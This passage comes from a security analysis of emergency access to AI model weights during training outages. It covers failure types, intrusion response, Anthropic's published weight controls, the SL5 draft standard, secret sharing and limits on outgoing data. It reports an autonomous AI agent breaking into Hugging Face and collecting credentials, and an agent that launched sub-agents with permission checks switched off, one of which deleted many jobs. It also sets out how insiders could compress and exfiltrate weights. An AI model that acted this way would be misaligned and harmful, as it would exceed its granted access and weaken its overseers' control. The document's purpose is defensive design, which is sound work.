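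The people repairing the storage may not work for the company that owns the model. This matters much less if the checkpoints are encrypted and the storage staff don't have the key. Without encryption, level 2 becomes level 3, because anyone who can move the file can read it.

### Looking for bad numbers

A faulty chip sometimes produces a wrong result without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the wrong value can spread into the model's weights while the loss still looks normal. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to such corruption, and that Google expected one case every week or two while training Gemini.

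In Meta's newer data, numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 consecutive weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million. Engineers found the machine responsible by working backwards from the position of those weights in the model. This was a level 3 task because a person or a program had to look at individual weights.

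A person may not have to look at the weights, though. A tool could have reported that 32 weights in a certain block were far too large, and which machine had held them, without showing anyone the other weights. Reflection already recorded summary statistics for each layer of Beam during training.

ByteDance can often investigate a training incident without using the model's real weights. When the loss stops being a valid number, its system first runs standard hardware tests. If those find nothing, every machine loads a reference model with preset weights, runs one training step on the same input and reports the output. A machine whose output differs by even one bit is faulty. Invalid numbers accounted for 148 of ByteDance's roughly 55,000 incidents, or 0.3%.

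Some errors in the weights come from code, and engineers can find those by reading the code. In *Plumbline* (2026), a checkpoint conversion program swapped the rows and columns of some matrices in all 32 of a model's expert blocks. The matrices were square, so shape checks did not detect the error. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell as usual and the run passed its stability checks. The researchers found the mistake in the conversion code.

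Level 3 therefore probably accounts for at most 5% of interruptions. If a company builds tools like ByteDance's, the share that requires a person to read weights could be well under 1%.

### Taking weights out

Neither Meta's list of causes nor ByteDance's includes a failure that obviously requires level 4. K2-Horizon's checkpoints do leave the cluster, but on a schedule rather than in response to an emergency.

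A company might need to move the weights to another site if its training cluster lost power and it couldn't wait for the power to return. Several power failures made Reflection's entire fleet unusable. A company can prepare for this by keeping an encrypted copy at the second site, so that nobody has to export the weights during an outage.

### What responders do during an intrusion

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset let the agent run code on a data-processing machine. The agent took over that machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. A similar intruder could reach a training run by the same route, although this incident wasn't an attack on one.

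Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. These are all level 1 tasks, and some are too urgent to wait for approval. At 10 gigabits per second, an attacker could copy 1 TB of weights in about 13 minutes, and could take three-quarters of them during a ten-minute wait for permission to cut the connection.

Replacing an encryption key can be a level 2 task. Companies often encrypt each file with its own key, and then encrypt that key with a master key. If the intruder may have only the master key, software can re-encrypt the short file keys in moments. If the intruder may have the file keys too, software has to decrypt and re-encrypt every checkpoint. This takes longer but still doesn't require a person to read a checkpoint. Neither measure affects copies the intruder has already taken and decrypted.

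Software can check whether an intruder has altered a checkpoint by computing its hash and comparing it with the one recorded when the checkpoint was saved. If the intruder could have changed the recorded hash too, this check isn't useful, and investigators may have to compare the weights themselves with an older copy, which is level 3. A falling loss after training resumes wouldn't show that the weights are intact, because the loss in the *Plumbline* example fell even with scrambled weights.

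### Forensic images contain weights

Investigators prefer to copy a machine's memory before anyone restarts it, because a restart erases the evidence in memory. They may also copy its disks. On a training cluster, these copies, called forensic images, can contain weights.

Lablup found that the buffer for outgoing checkpoints took up about 48 gigabytes of main memory on 48 of the 60 machines in a training job. The program reserves this buffer once and reuses it, so each machine's part of the last checkpoint probably stays in memory until the next save. After a restart, each machine also had about 200 gigabytes of checkpoint and training data in its file cache, and some of that data seems to have survived from one session to the next. A memory image could therefore contain weights even if the job had ended.

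An image of one machine would usually hold only part of a model, but investigators of a large intrusion copy many machines. The job on Lablup's cluster spread each copy of the model across the GPUs of ten machines. Ordinary tools for copying memory usually skip the GPUs, but if they were included, images of those ten machines could together hold the complete model. A disk image would also include ByteDance's backups on local disks.

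Encrypting the checkpoints doesn't keep the weights out of memory images, since the program has to decrypt the weights to use them. The images are also easy to overlook. An investigator is likely to name them after machines and store them with the evidence, under the security team's access rules, perhaps for years if there is a court case. Outside specialists may need them too. Hugging Face brought in such specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, though it doesn't mention making memory images.

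This risk is an inference from how training software uses memory, not from a known theft. It suggests a company should protect an image of a training machine as strictly as a checkpoint. Investigators may also need fewer images than they expect. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, using a language model on its own machines so that the credentials in the log stayed there.

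### When the approver's account may be stolen

An intruder who has collected credentials may control both the requester's account and the approver's. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, one shared credential in the attack belonged to the group with full control of a Kubernetes cluster. An intruder with that control might not need to steal an approver's login, because they could change the approval service if it ran on the same cluster.

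It can take days to find out which accounts to distrust. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, attributes the attack to an accident at OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI started revoking the affected credentials in its own systems on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

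A company could stop all level 3 and level 4 access until at least two approvers have proved who they are by some means that the intruder couldn't reach, such as meeting in person with new security keys. This would be better than revoking every approver's login at once, which would leave nobody able to approve anything. In the meantime, responders could still isolate machines, revoke logins, and save memory images straight into encrypted files. The decision about who may open those files could wait until the approvers are back.

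This would slow the investigation a little, but it would also stop an intruder from getting a request for the weights approved during the incident, when everyone is making unusual requests.

### What ten minutes of waiting costs

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a cluster the size of Beam's costs this much while it sits idle:

*6,144 × $2 ≈ $12,300 an hour*

A ten-minute wait for approval therefore costs about $2,000. The main Beam run had 103 recoveries in 21.9 days. Suppose somebody had to read weights in 5.5% of them. That figure is Meta's share for numerical problems, and it is probably too high.

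| Who waits ten minutes for approval | Waits | Idle time | Cost | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only engineers who need to read weights | 6 | 1 hour | $12,300 | 0.2% |
| Everyone who recovers the job | 103 | 17 hours | $211,000 | 3.3% |

The price per hour is a guess, but the shares in the last column don't depend on it. They are a reason to require approval for reading weights but not for restarts. On Meta's cluster of 100,000 GPUs, recovery already takes up to ten minutes out of every 18, so adding a ten-minute approval to each restart could leave no time for training.

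Ten minutes is also short compared with the work that follows. ByteDance took 71 minutes on average to deal with invalid numbers, and Meta's investigations took hours or days. On Lablup's cluster, the median manual recovery took 3.3 hours and the longest took 53 hours, because some failures happened at night or at the weekend.

Waiting for approval adds only idle time, since the run loses its unsaved work when it crashes. That lost work can account for more GPU time than the idling. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) attributes about 130 lost GPU-hours to one silent hang on 16 GPUs. The hang itself took 48, and the rest went to repeating work the program hadn't saved.

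Newer training methods make waiting even cheaper. Salpekar and colleagues divide a cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that the others can continue when one fails. On 100,000 GPUs, a ten-minute wait would idle only one group and cost roughly $1,700 to $3,300. If corrupted numbers have already spread to the other groups, the whole run may still have to stop.

The estimate depends most on how quickly the approver answers. If each of the six approvals took an hour because the approver was asleep, the cost would rise to about $74,000, which is enough to pay for many night shifts. Reflection had two people on call at all times during the Beam run, and a company with a similar rota could make one of them the approver.

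## What have AI developers and standards said about emergency access?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires a second person's approval before an employee can access model weights. Its published descriptions of this control don't explain what to do if nobody is available to approve, although Anthropic has redacted part of one description.

After its December 2024 outage, OpenAI promised break-glass mechanisms for reaching the software that manages its clusters. Google's published controls cover its production services in general. Anthropic's documents deal specifically with weights, as does a March 2026 draft standard for very secure AI facilities. The draft standard is much stricter, but it also leaves emergency access unresolved.

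### How Anthropic grants access to weights

In October 2024, Anthropic used its public log of safety policy changes to announce a non-binding plan to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" (Anthropic, 2026). Employees would get temporary access with as few permissions as possible, and researchers would get tools that work without direct access to the weights.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the result. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of safeguards that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to weights goes through these steps:

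1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a justification.
3. A second party authorises the request at the time the employee makes it.
4. The access expires automatically after a limited period.

This is just-in-time access with two-party control, not break-glass access.

The third step rules out advance approval for the whole of the next week, as well as after-the-fact approval like that in the FBI's blanket letters. It also requires an approver to be available whenever someone needs access, including at night. Anthropic doesn't specify who the second party may be, so the approver could be a teammate who is just as keen to restart the run. Anthropic also doesn't mention checking the justification against an incident ticket.

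In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that a second employee must approve requests for weights "and other sensitive resources". A footnote to that sentence says that Anthropic has removed some content for public safety. The next edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and lists weight security under "blocking interventions", separately from monitoring after the event. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, the August report names ten controls on weights, including two-party approval. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and didn't identify which six.

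The missing text might include an emergency exception, or there might not be one. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe a way around its approval system, since that could help a thief. But it could probably disclose whether an emergency route exists, and how many people it takes to use it, without helping a thief much. Google has published both facts about its own services.

### What the engineer needs besides an approver

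The approver is only one of the things that have to work at two in the morning. In the February report, Anthropic also lists these controls:

- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems that contain weights.
- Sensitive systems reject operations from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.
- Privileged cloud identities have to authenticate again every hour.

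These are sensible defences against a stolen password, but an emergency path that relies on them can't be used to repair them. The hourly login is the easiest of these dependencies to overlook. The median manual recovery on Lablup's cluster took 3.3 hours, so an engineer doing a similar repair would have to log in again three times. If the identity service failed during the repair, the engineer could lose access within the hour. Anthropic may well have a recovery procedure for this, but the published list doesn't include one.

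Some of Anthropic's more recent changes would make emergency access less dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so getting into a cluster to repair it doesn't automatically let an engineer send files out. It also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

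The word "reducing" suggests that some of those accounts remain, nearly two years after the plan to remove persistent access. Some must remain because the software that runs a model needs to load its weights at any hour. Accounts that belong to people are harder to justify, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there are.

### Why emergency responders fall outside the threat model

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers theft by hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, who are employees with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access or "can request time-limited access" to those systems.

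"Sophisticated" here refers to an insider's access, not their skill, so a new operator on the emergency list counts as a sophisticated insider even if a skilled hacker in the sales department counts only as a basic one.

Anybody who can use break-glass access to reach the weights can, by definition, request time-limited access to them. If *E* is the list of such people, *A* the people with persistent access and *R* those who can request it temporarily, then:

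*E ⊆ A ∪ R*

The standard excludes everyone in *A ∪ R*, and therefore everyone in *E*. The definition also refers to systems that process weights, not only to the weights themselves. An engineer who can log in to a training machine to replace a driver would probably count, even if they never open a checkpoint, but someone who can only restart a job through the scheduler might not.

A company could therefore put a hundred more engineers on the emergency list, which would make theft easier, without making the standard harder to meet. The standard might even become slightly easier to meet, because the company would have a hundred fewer basic insiders to defend against.

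The people covered by the exclusion are still supervised, because two-party control applies to exactly the employees who request temporary access. It should stop many of them from acting alone, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its safeguards are enough to stop them. Anthropic instead emphasises that someone who takes over a single account is less likely to reach the weights.

### Two reasons for the exclusion

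Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic widened the exclusion and activated ASL-3. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change, starting from the harms that ASL-3 is meant to prevent.

One such harm is that AI could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic argues that this danger depends on large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) is more likely to cause than a theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thinks they add little to the risk. The other harm is sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally doesn't require stealing the weights.

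The argument about jailbreaks holds if a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer. It is much weaker if the thief posts them online, because one employee could then give everyone a model without safeguards. Having few possible thieves makes theft less likely, but it doesn't limit how many people could use a stolen copy.

By February 2026 Anthropic was giving a different reason, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is compatible with the earlier explanation but more useful to anyone designing emergency access, because it means the company doesn't yet consider itself able to stop a determined insider who has a route to the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added in August that no developer of the most advanced models could do so.

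The newest version of the policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and doesn't mention emergency access, but one of its recommendations would bring emergency responders back into the threat model. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, couldn't use the AI to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone.

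As part of its own plan for that stage, Anthropic intends to collect logs of all critical AI-development activities and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems.

### Insiders at other companies

The people who repair the machines may not work for the developer. Anthropic offers its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams should cover teams at those three companies.

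Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval of access for model deployments. It is unclear whether this requirement covers a cloud provider's own emergency procedures. If a provider's engineer can override a lock to repair a server that is running Claude, access depends on the provider's approval. A developer negotiating a cloud contract should ask who can use such an override and whether the developer will be told when it is used.

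### "Exceptions and bypasses"

In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as further work, along with better tracking of how quickly staff resolve exceptions. In security work, an exception is often permission to leave a control off temporarily, for instance because an old system doesn't support it. The list therefore shows that Anthropic had ways around its controls in May 2025, but it doesn't show that any of them was for emergencies.

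Two incidents from the August report, as ai.rud.is describes them, show how such arrangements can go wrong. In the first, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic didn't log this employee's AI use or include it in automated monitoring. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

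In the second incident, from May 2025 to April 2026, outside contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the filters that normally block dangerous biological information. About 50,000 people had this access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. Anthropic later ran a new filter over the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

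Both incidents involved bypasses that left no proper record, though neither involved break-glass access or, as far as anyone has reported, stolen weights. Anthropic could investigate the contractors' conversations because it had stored them separately from the filter's log, but it had no such record of the deleted jobs. An emergency override for weights should have its own test, in which someone uses the override and then checks that the alert and the log entry arrived.

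### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop:

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

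Anthropic's ASL-3 standard differs from RAND's SL3. SL3 covers insiders, while ASL-3 leaves out those with the best access. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic says the most dangerous future models would likely need security roughly in line with SL4.

The security levels describe attackers and don't settle how an emergency override should work, but they affect how much a company can trust the engineer who requests the override and the person who approves it. At SL3, the main worry might be one dishonest engineer, whom an honest approver can stop. A state that spends years on an operation could bribe or threaten both people.

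### The SL5 draft

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out what the top level might require. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, though being thanked doesn't imply endorsement. The document is version 0.1, and they expect to revise it considerably.

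The defence is designed against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as training systems. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

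Several of the rules would change what an engineer can do during an outage:

- *Approval.* Operations on weights need two people, and at least one must be a custodian, someone with the highest of five levels of vetting.
- *Presence.* Two authorised people must be present at all times in the protected areas. Anyone without the highest vetting needs a constant escort, including equipment suppliers.
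- *Code.* Nobody may use an interactive coding environment inside an enclave. All code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there.

The engineer with the stalled run couldn't fix it from home, because every point of access to the network has to be inside a protected area. Somebody would have to work nights or drive in. Keeping two people on site around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, without allowing for holidays or sickness. An approver inside the area couldn't confirm a request on a mobile phone either, because the draft bans wireless devices there.

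Thiergart and colleagues' coding rule is stricter than Google's policy on shell access, which lets a few teams log in to a machine with approval and makes an exception for lockouts. Their rule has no such exception. An engineer who met an unfamiliar fault in an enclave would have to write a diagnostic program elsewhere, then have it tested and signed, so companies would need to prepare tools for likely faults in advance. ByteDance's test with a reference model would suit an enclave well, because it is the same program every time and doesn't use the real weights.

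An urgent fix from a supplier would also take longer to arrive. Data from outside has to wait in a separate staging area until it passes screening for malicious content, and people must review at least a sample of what the screening software flags. Software for an enclave must then be tested and signed. The delay would be a problem during a storage failure, but an attacker with $1 billion might well try to get in through a supplier's emergency patch.

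How burdensome the approval rule is could depend heavily on what counts as an operation on weights. If restarting a job counted, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs might need a custodian's approval every 18 minutes. The draft lets each company decide which commands need two people, so a company could exempt restarts that use approved code and include anything that reads or copies a checkpoint.

### The missing override

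The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is written as additions to the NIST catalogue of controls. It adopts AC-3(2), dual authorisation, and reprints NIST's caution that this control can be risky when an immediate response is needed. The draft adds the rule about custodians but doesn't advise on how an AI company should weigh that risk.

The group's section on access control doesn't include AC-3(10), the audited override, but it doesn't ban it either. The first version covers only measures that a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware, and the group intends to add most of the controls from existing high-security standards later. A company can write an emergency procedure in a few weeks, so leaving that for a later version is reasonable.

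Some decisions about emergencies can't wait that long, though. If a hardware limit on outgoing data has no bypass, nobody can add one during a power failure, and much of the limit's value comes from that. The company therefore has to decide while designing the building whether a second site will hold an encrypted copy of the weights. It also has to recruit and vet enough custodians to cover night shifts. The group wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and a company that starts looking for these custodians only then may not find them in time.

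## How can an emergency path to weights be built so that one person cannot take them?

An emergency path should let an engineer working alone at night restart a stalled training run without being able to take the weights. A company can build one from parts that other organisations already use, such as Google's safe proxies and keys that work only when several people use them together. Nobody has reported trying all these parts together on a training cluster, so it is an inference that the whole design would work.

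### Grant only the level that the repair needs

Repairs range from restarting jobs (level 1) and moving encrypted checkpoints (level 2) to reading weights (level 3) and taking them out (level 4). The emergency grant should match the repair:

| Level | What the grant allows | Who else has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restart approved code, isolate a machine, revoke a login | Nobody; on-call staff already have this permission |
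| 2 | Reconnect storage, restore an encrypted checkpoint | Nobody |
| 3 | Examine particular weights inside the protected environment | One approver from another team |
| 4 | Send weights to a particular destination | Two approvers from different teams |

The one exception to Level 2 should be deleting a checkpoint, which should require a second person. Deletion reveals nothing, but an angry engineer could use it to destroy months of training.

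A level 3 grant can still expose far too much if it opens the whole model. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) proposes a way to keep such grants small. Software copies the requested part of the data into an isolated environment, disconnects from the source, and only then lets the user in. The paper compares this to a man trap, an entrance where one door has to close before the other opens. If a fault has corrupted 32 weights, the environment could hold only the block that contains them. The system should also track how much of the model each person has seen in total, since an engineer could otherwise collect the model by asking for a different block every week.

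### What no lone override may change

Some protections should stay in place during any override that one person can start:

- the limit on outgoing data
- the encryption of checkpoints
- the log, on a system that the engineer can't control
- the second person's approval for reading or exporting weights

Leaving these off the list of emergency permissions isn't enough, because an engineer may be able to reach them indirectly. The company can check by working out everything that each person *u* could reach alone. It starts with *u*'s ordinary permissions and adds every override that *u* can use without approval. Then it adds anything that those permissions would let *u* grant to themselves, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If *R(u)* is the result, the design should satisfy, for everyone:

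*read weights ∉ R(u)* and *lift a protection ∉ R(u)*

This is laborious and finds only the routes that somebody has written down, but it should still catch the obvious ones, such as permission to edit the access policy. Barrett and colleagues expect that policy to become one of a company's most security-sensitive pieces of configuration, so changing it should also require two people.

Many companies would probably fail the test at the identity service, because whoever repairs it could give themselves both the Weight Reader and Export Approver roles. The requirement for a second person therefore can't depend only on database records. If the weights are encrypted and using the decryption key takes several people, an engineer who edits the records still can't decrypt the weights alone.

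### Keys that take several people

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover the key and *k* − 1 of them reveal nothing about it. A similar rule is impractical to enforce with physical locks. If eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

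Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points a parabola, and so on. To share a key *D*, the company picks a random curve that has the value *D* at zero:

*q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)*

Here *p* is a prime number larger than *D* and *n*, and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. The first holder gets *q(1)*, the second gets *q(2)*, and so on.

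Suppose that the key *D* is 7, *p* is 11 and any two of five holders should be able to recover the key. The company picks a random line, say *q(x) = 7 + 3x*. The five shares are the values of *q(1)* to *q(5)* modulo 11, which are 10, 2, 5, 8 and 0. Holders 1 and 3 together know that the line passes through (1, 10) and (3, 5). Only one line passes through both points, and its value at zero is the key, 7. Holder 1 alone knows only one point. For every possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through that point, so holder 1 learns nothing about the key. The same arithmetic works for real keys, which are far longer.

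Requiring every key holder to take part is a mistake, because one lost part then blocks access. An association of cryptographers split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three parts to decrypt the result, but one trustee lost theirs. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association had to rerun the vote and would require only two of the three parts this time. If each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing their part, this change lowers the chance of losing the result from 5.9% to about 0.12%. The drawback is that two trustees can now decrypt the votes without the third.

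Shamir also describes giving a company's president enough shares to act alone. That may be convenient for signing cheques, but for weights it would let one person take them, which the shares are supposed to prevent. When a holder leaves, the company can issue new shares of the same key that won't combine with the old ones. However, enough old shares together can still reconstruct the key, so replacing it is safer if several holders have left.

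### What the shares should unlock

HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, already uses shares in this way. According to HashiCorp, a single operator with top-level privileges can lock the data during an intrusion by sealing Vault, but unsealing it requires the key shares. The same arrangement would suit the weights on a training cluster.

HashiCorp's *Regenerate a Vault root token* explains how the holders of Vault's key shares can together create an emergency token that gives access to every Vault operation. Whoever decodes that token can then act without the other holders. For weights, the shares should instead authorise one action, such as decrypting one block inside an isolated environment, and leave nobody with a master credential.

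Shamir suggested a device that assembles the key, uses it and destroys the copy, although the company then has to trust the device. NIST describes schemes in which the holders' machines decrypt jointly, so nobody has to assemble the key. These schemes are still some way from being standards, since NIST (2026) issued its first call for submissions in January. Both approaches protect only the key. The decrypted weights still have to exist somewhere, and anyone who can copy them from there does not need the key.

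Training machines also need the key, and they can't wait for people to approve each request when a large job may restart several times a day. The key service therefore has to release the key automatically, but only to hardware that proves it is running approved code. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to be able to prove this without relying on the host computer, but they acknowledge that current chips don't meet their requirements.

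The key service can fail too. HashiCorp's *Generate root tokens using unseal keys* notes that the holders don't have to log in to create an emergency token, which helps if the identity service is down, but Vault must already be open. Some companies let an outside key service open Vault automatically after a restart. The holders then have recovery keys, which authorise actions but don't decrypt anything. HashiCorp warns that these keys can't open Vault if the outside service is unavailable, and a company might discover this only during a lockout.

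### How many key holders?

These figures are illustrative. Suppose each holder answers an emergency call with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of five answer is:

*1 − 0.3⁵ − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 96.9%*

With more holders, an emergency request is more likely to be answered, but a thief also has more people to try to recruit. The last column of the table is based on the same assumption as the earlier example about approvers, that each person has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal the weights.

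| Shares needed | Enough holders answer | Enough holders are willing to steal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 96.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 83.7% | 1 in 100 million |
| 2 of 8 | 99.9% | 1 in 36,000 |
| 3 of 8 | 98.9% | 1 in 18 million |

Requiring any three of eight people to approve access is better than requiring two of five, because a thief would need two accomplices instead of one, and access would still work with five people unavailable instead of three. A company that can find eight people it trusts should probably choose three of eight, although a small company may struggle to find even five.

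The answer rates hold only if holders miss calls for separate reasons, such as a dead phone or a loud party. If the paging system is down, none of them will answer. Suppose this happens in 5% of emergencies. At least two of eight holders then respond 94.9% of the time, and adding holders cannot raise this above 95%. A second way of calling them that fails equally often but independently of the first would raise it to 99.6%.

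In the recovery chapter of its book on security and reliability, Google recommends choosing an emergency communication channel with as few dependencies as possible. Telephone conferences, an obvious choice, increasingly run over the internet. Google also asks what responders should do if an attacker is reading the company's chat. Key holders should agree in advance how to recognise each other without using that chat.

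### How much data can leave in one night?

A limit on outgoing data works even if every other control has failed. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends such limits alongside strong identity checks and rapid revocation of access, and notes that Anthropic uses them.

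Take a model with 1 TB of weights and a limit of 10 megabits per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so a full copy takes:

*8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days*

An insider can remove at most 18 GB, or 1.8% of the model, in one four-hour emergency session, but could remove all of it in 56 sessions. The limit therefore has to apply to the total across sessions. It also has to apply across people, or two engineers could each take half.

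Compression weakens the limit much more. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that thieves could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss. Smaller models also take less time to copy:

| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second | Four-hour sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB model | 1,000 GB | 9.3 days | 56 |
| The same model, 16 times smaller | 62.5 GB | 14 hours | 4 |
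| The same model, 100 times smaller | 10 GB | 2.2 hours | 1 |
| Model with 70 billion weights, uncompressed | 140 GB | 31 hours | 8 |

With the strongest compression, someone could steal the weights in a single session. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a limit clearly isn't sufficient if the weights could be stolen in ten hours, and 14 hours leaves little margin by that standard.

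The company should work backwards from the smallest useful copy. If *M* is the size of the smallest model worth protecting, *c* is the strongest compression that the company thinks possible and *W* is all the data that leaves over a long period, the limit should ensure that:

*W < M / c*

For the 1 TB model and 100-fold compression, *W* has to stay below 10 GB. Spread over 30 days, that is about 31 kilobits per second, slower than a 1990s modem. A cluster used only for training might manage with this, because it mostly needs to send out logs and measurements, which compress well, but a cluster that also answers customers' questions couldn't. If the total resets each month, an insider could take half a copy in March and the rest in April, so unexplained traffic should keep counting after the month ends.

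Thiergart and colleagues concede that their hardware limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave, and that a company otherwise needs different controls. Beam's full 7.7 TB checkpoint would take 71 days to send at 10 megabits per second, so backups at another site would have to travel on disks. Because a 1 TB disk fits in a pocket, two people should handle every disk that leaves, and its key should reach the other site separately.

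### Evidence, expiry and clean-up

Before a level 3 request reaches an approver, software should check it against another team's monitoring and the record of who last changed the component. The approver can then judge whether the repair requires the weights, instead of whether the storage is broken.

The approver must also be someone other than the requester at every later stage, which is easy to get wrong in software. *A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (2025) includes code for emergency access to patient records. The code names two physicians, sets an expiry time and allows another 24 hours for someone to confirm the access with a justification. But either physician can confirm it, including the one who requested it.

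Emergency read access to weights should end when the alarm clears or a time limit expires, whichever comes first. Without the time limit, an insider could keep the access by prolonging the fault.

Short time limits cause trouble for the people who repair the access system itself. Google warns that a short-lived credential becomes a "time bomb" if the outage outlasts it. An outage can also begin just before credentials issued on a fixed schedule expire. Google's answer is to make emergency credentials last longer than any outage it expects, and to accept the extra risk. That risk is much smaller if the long-lived credential can restart services but can't read weights. Grants for weights can then stay short.

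To make sure clean-up happens, the system could start a list when access is granted and add every temporary copy, new account and exposed key to it. The incident would stay open until someone other than the engineer had deleted or replaced everything on the list.

### Should anyone be able to get in alone?

Bistolfi and colleagues think that companies shouldn't keep any standing permissions for emergencies. They call the usual approach of keeping a few powerful accounts always working in case of an outage "fundamentally flawed" and say that it often contributes to the incidents it is meant to solve. They propose emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and can only request them. Several people have to approve, the permissions switch off after a short time, and the security team gets an immediate alert.

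The paper's advice is good for most emergencies, but its evidence is weak. It blames a breach at Microsoft on "exactly this type of elevated access", but it also says the attacker got in through an old test account that had accumulated privileges over the years, which sounds more like neglect than emergency access. The paper also doesn't explain how anyone would approve a request when the approval service itself has broken.

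Google doesn't let anyone access its most sensitive services alone, except in a lockout. According to its recovery chapter, responders in different places may not be able to reach each other during a global outage, so Google puts self-contained versions of critical services on racks in several regions. People can then repair whatever they can reach and work outwards from there. If every repair required two people, a region with only one responder would have to wait, which is one reason a company might want such an exception.

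The disagreement shrinks if a person acting alone can restore the access system or stop a job but can't read weights. An engineer could then end a lockout without help. A thief with the same access would control the identity service but not the key shares, so the weights would stay encrypted.

This compromise fails when a repair really does require reading weights and too few other people answer. The run then has to wait until morning. Six repairs of this kind in a run was the earlier, probably high, estimate for a cluster of Beam's size, where an idle hour costs about $12,300. If two of five holders have to answer and a failed call means waiting eight hours, the expected cost over the whole run is:

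*6 × 0.031 × 8 × $12,300 ≈ $18,000*

That seems a small price for having no lone route to the weights.

A company could require two people even for lockouts. Key shares stored on physical devices work without the network, so two holders could meet in person and open the recovery login together. A company with staff on site all night should probably do this. For other companies, a recovery login that one person can use alone is a reasonable substitute, as long as it can't reach the weights.

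### A night when storage and identity both fail

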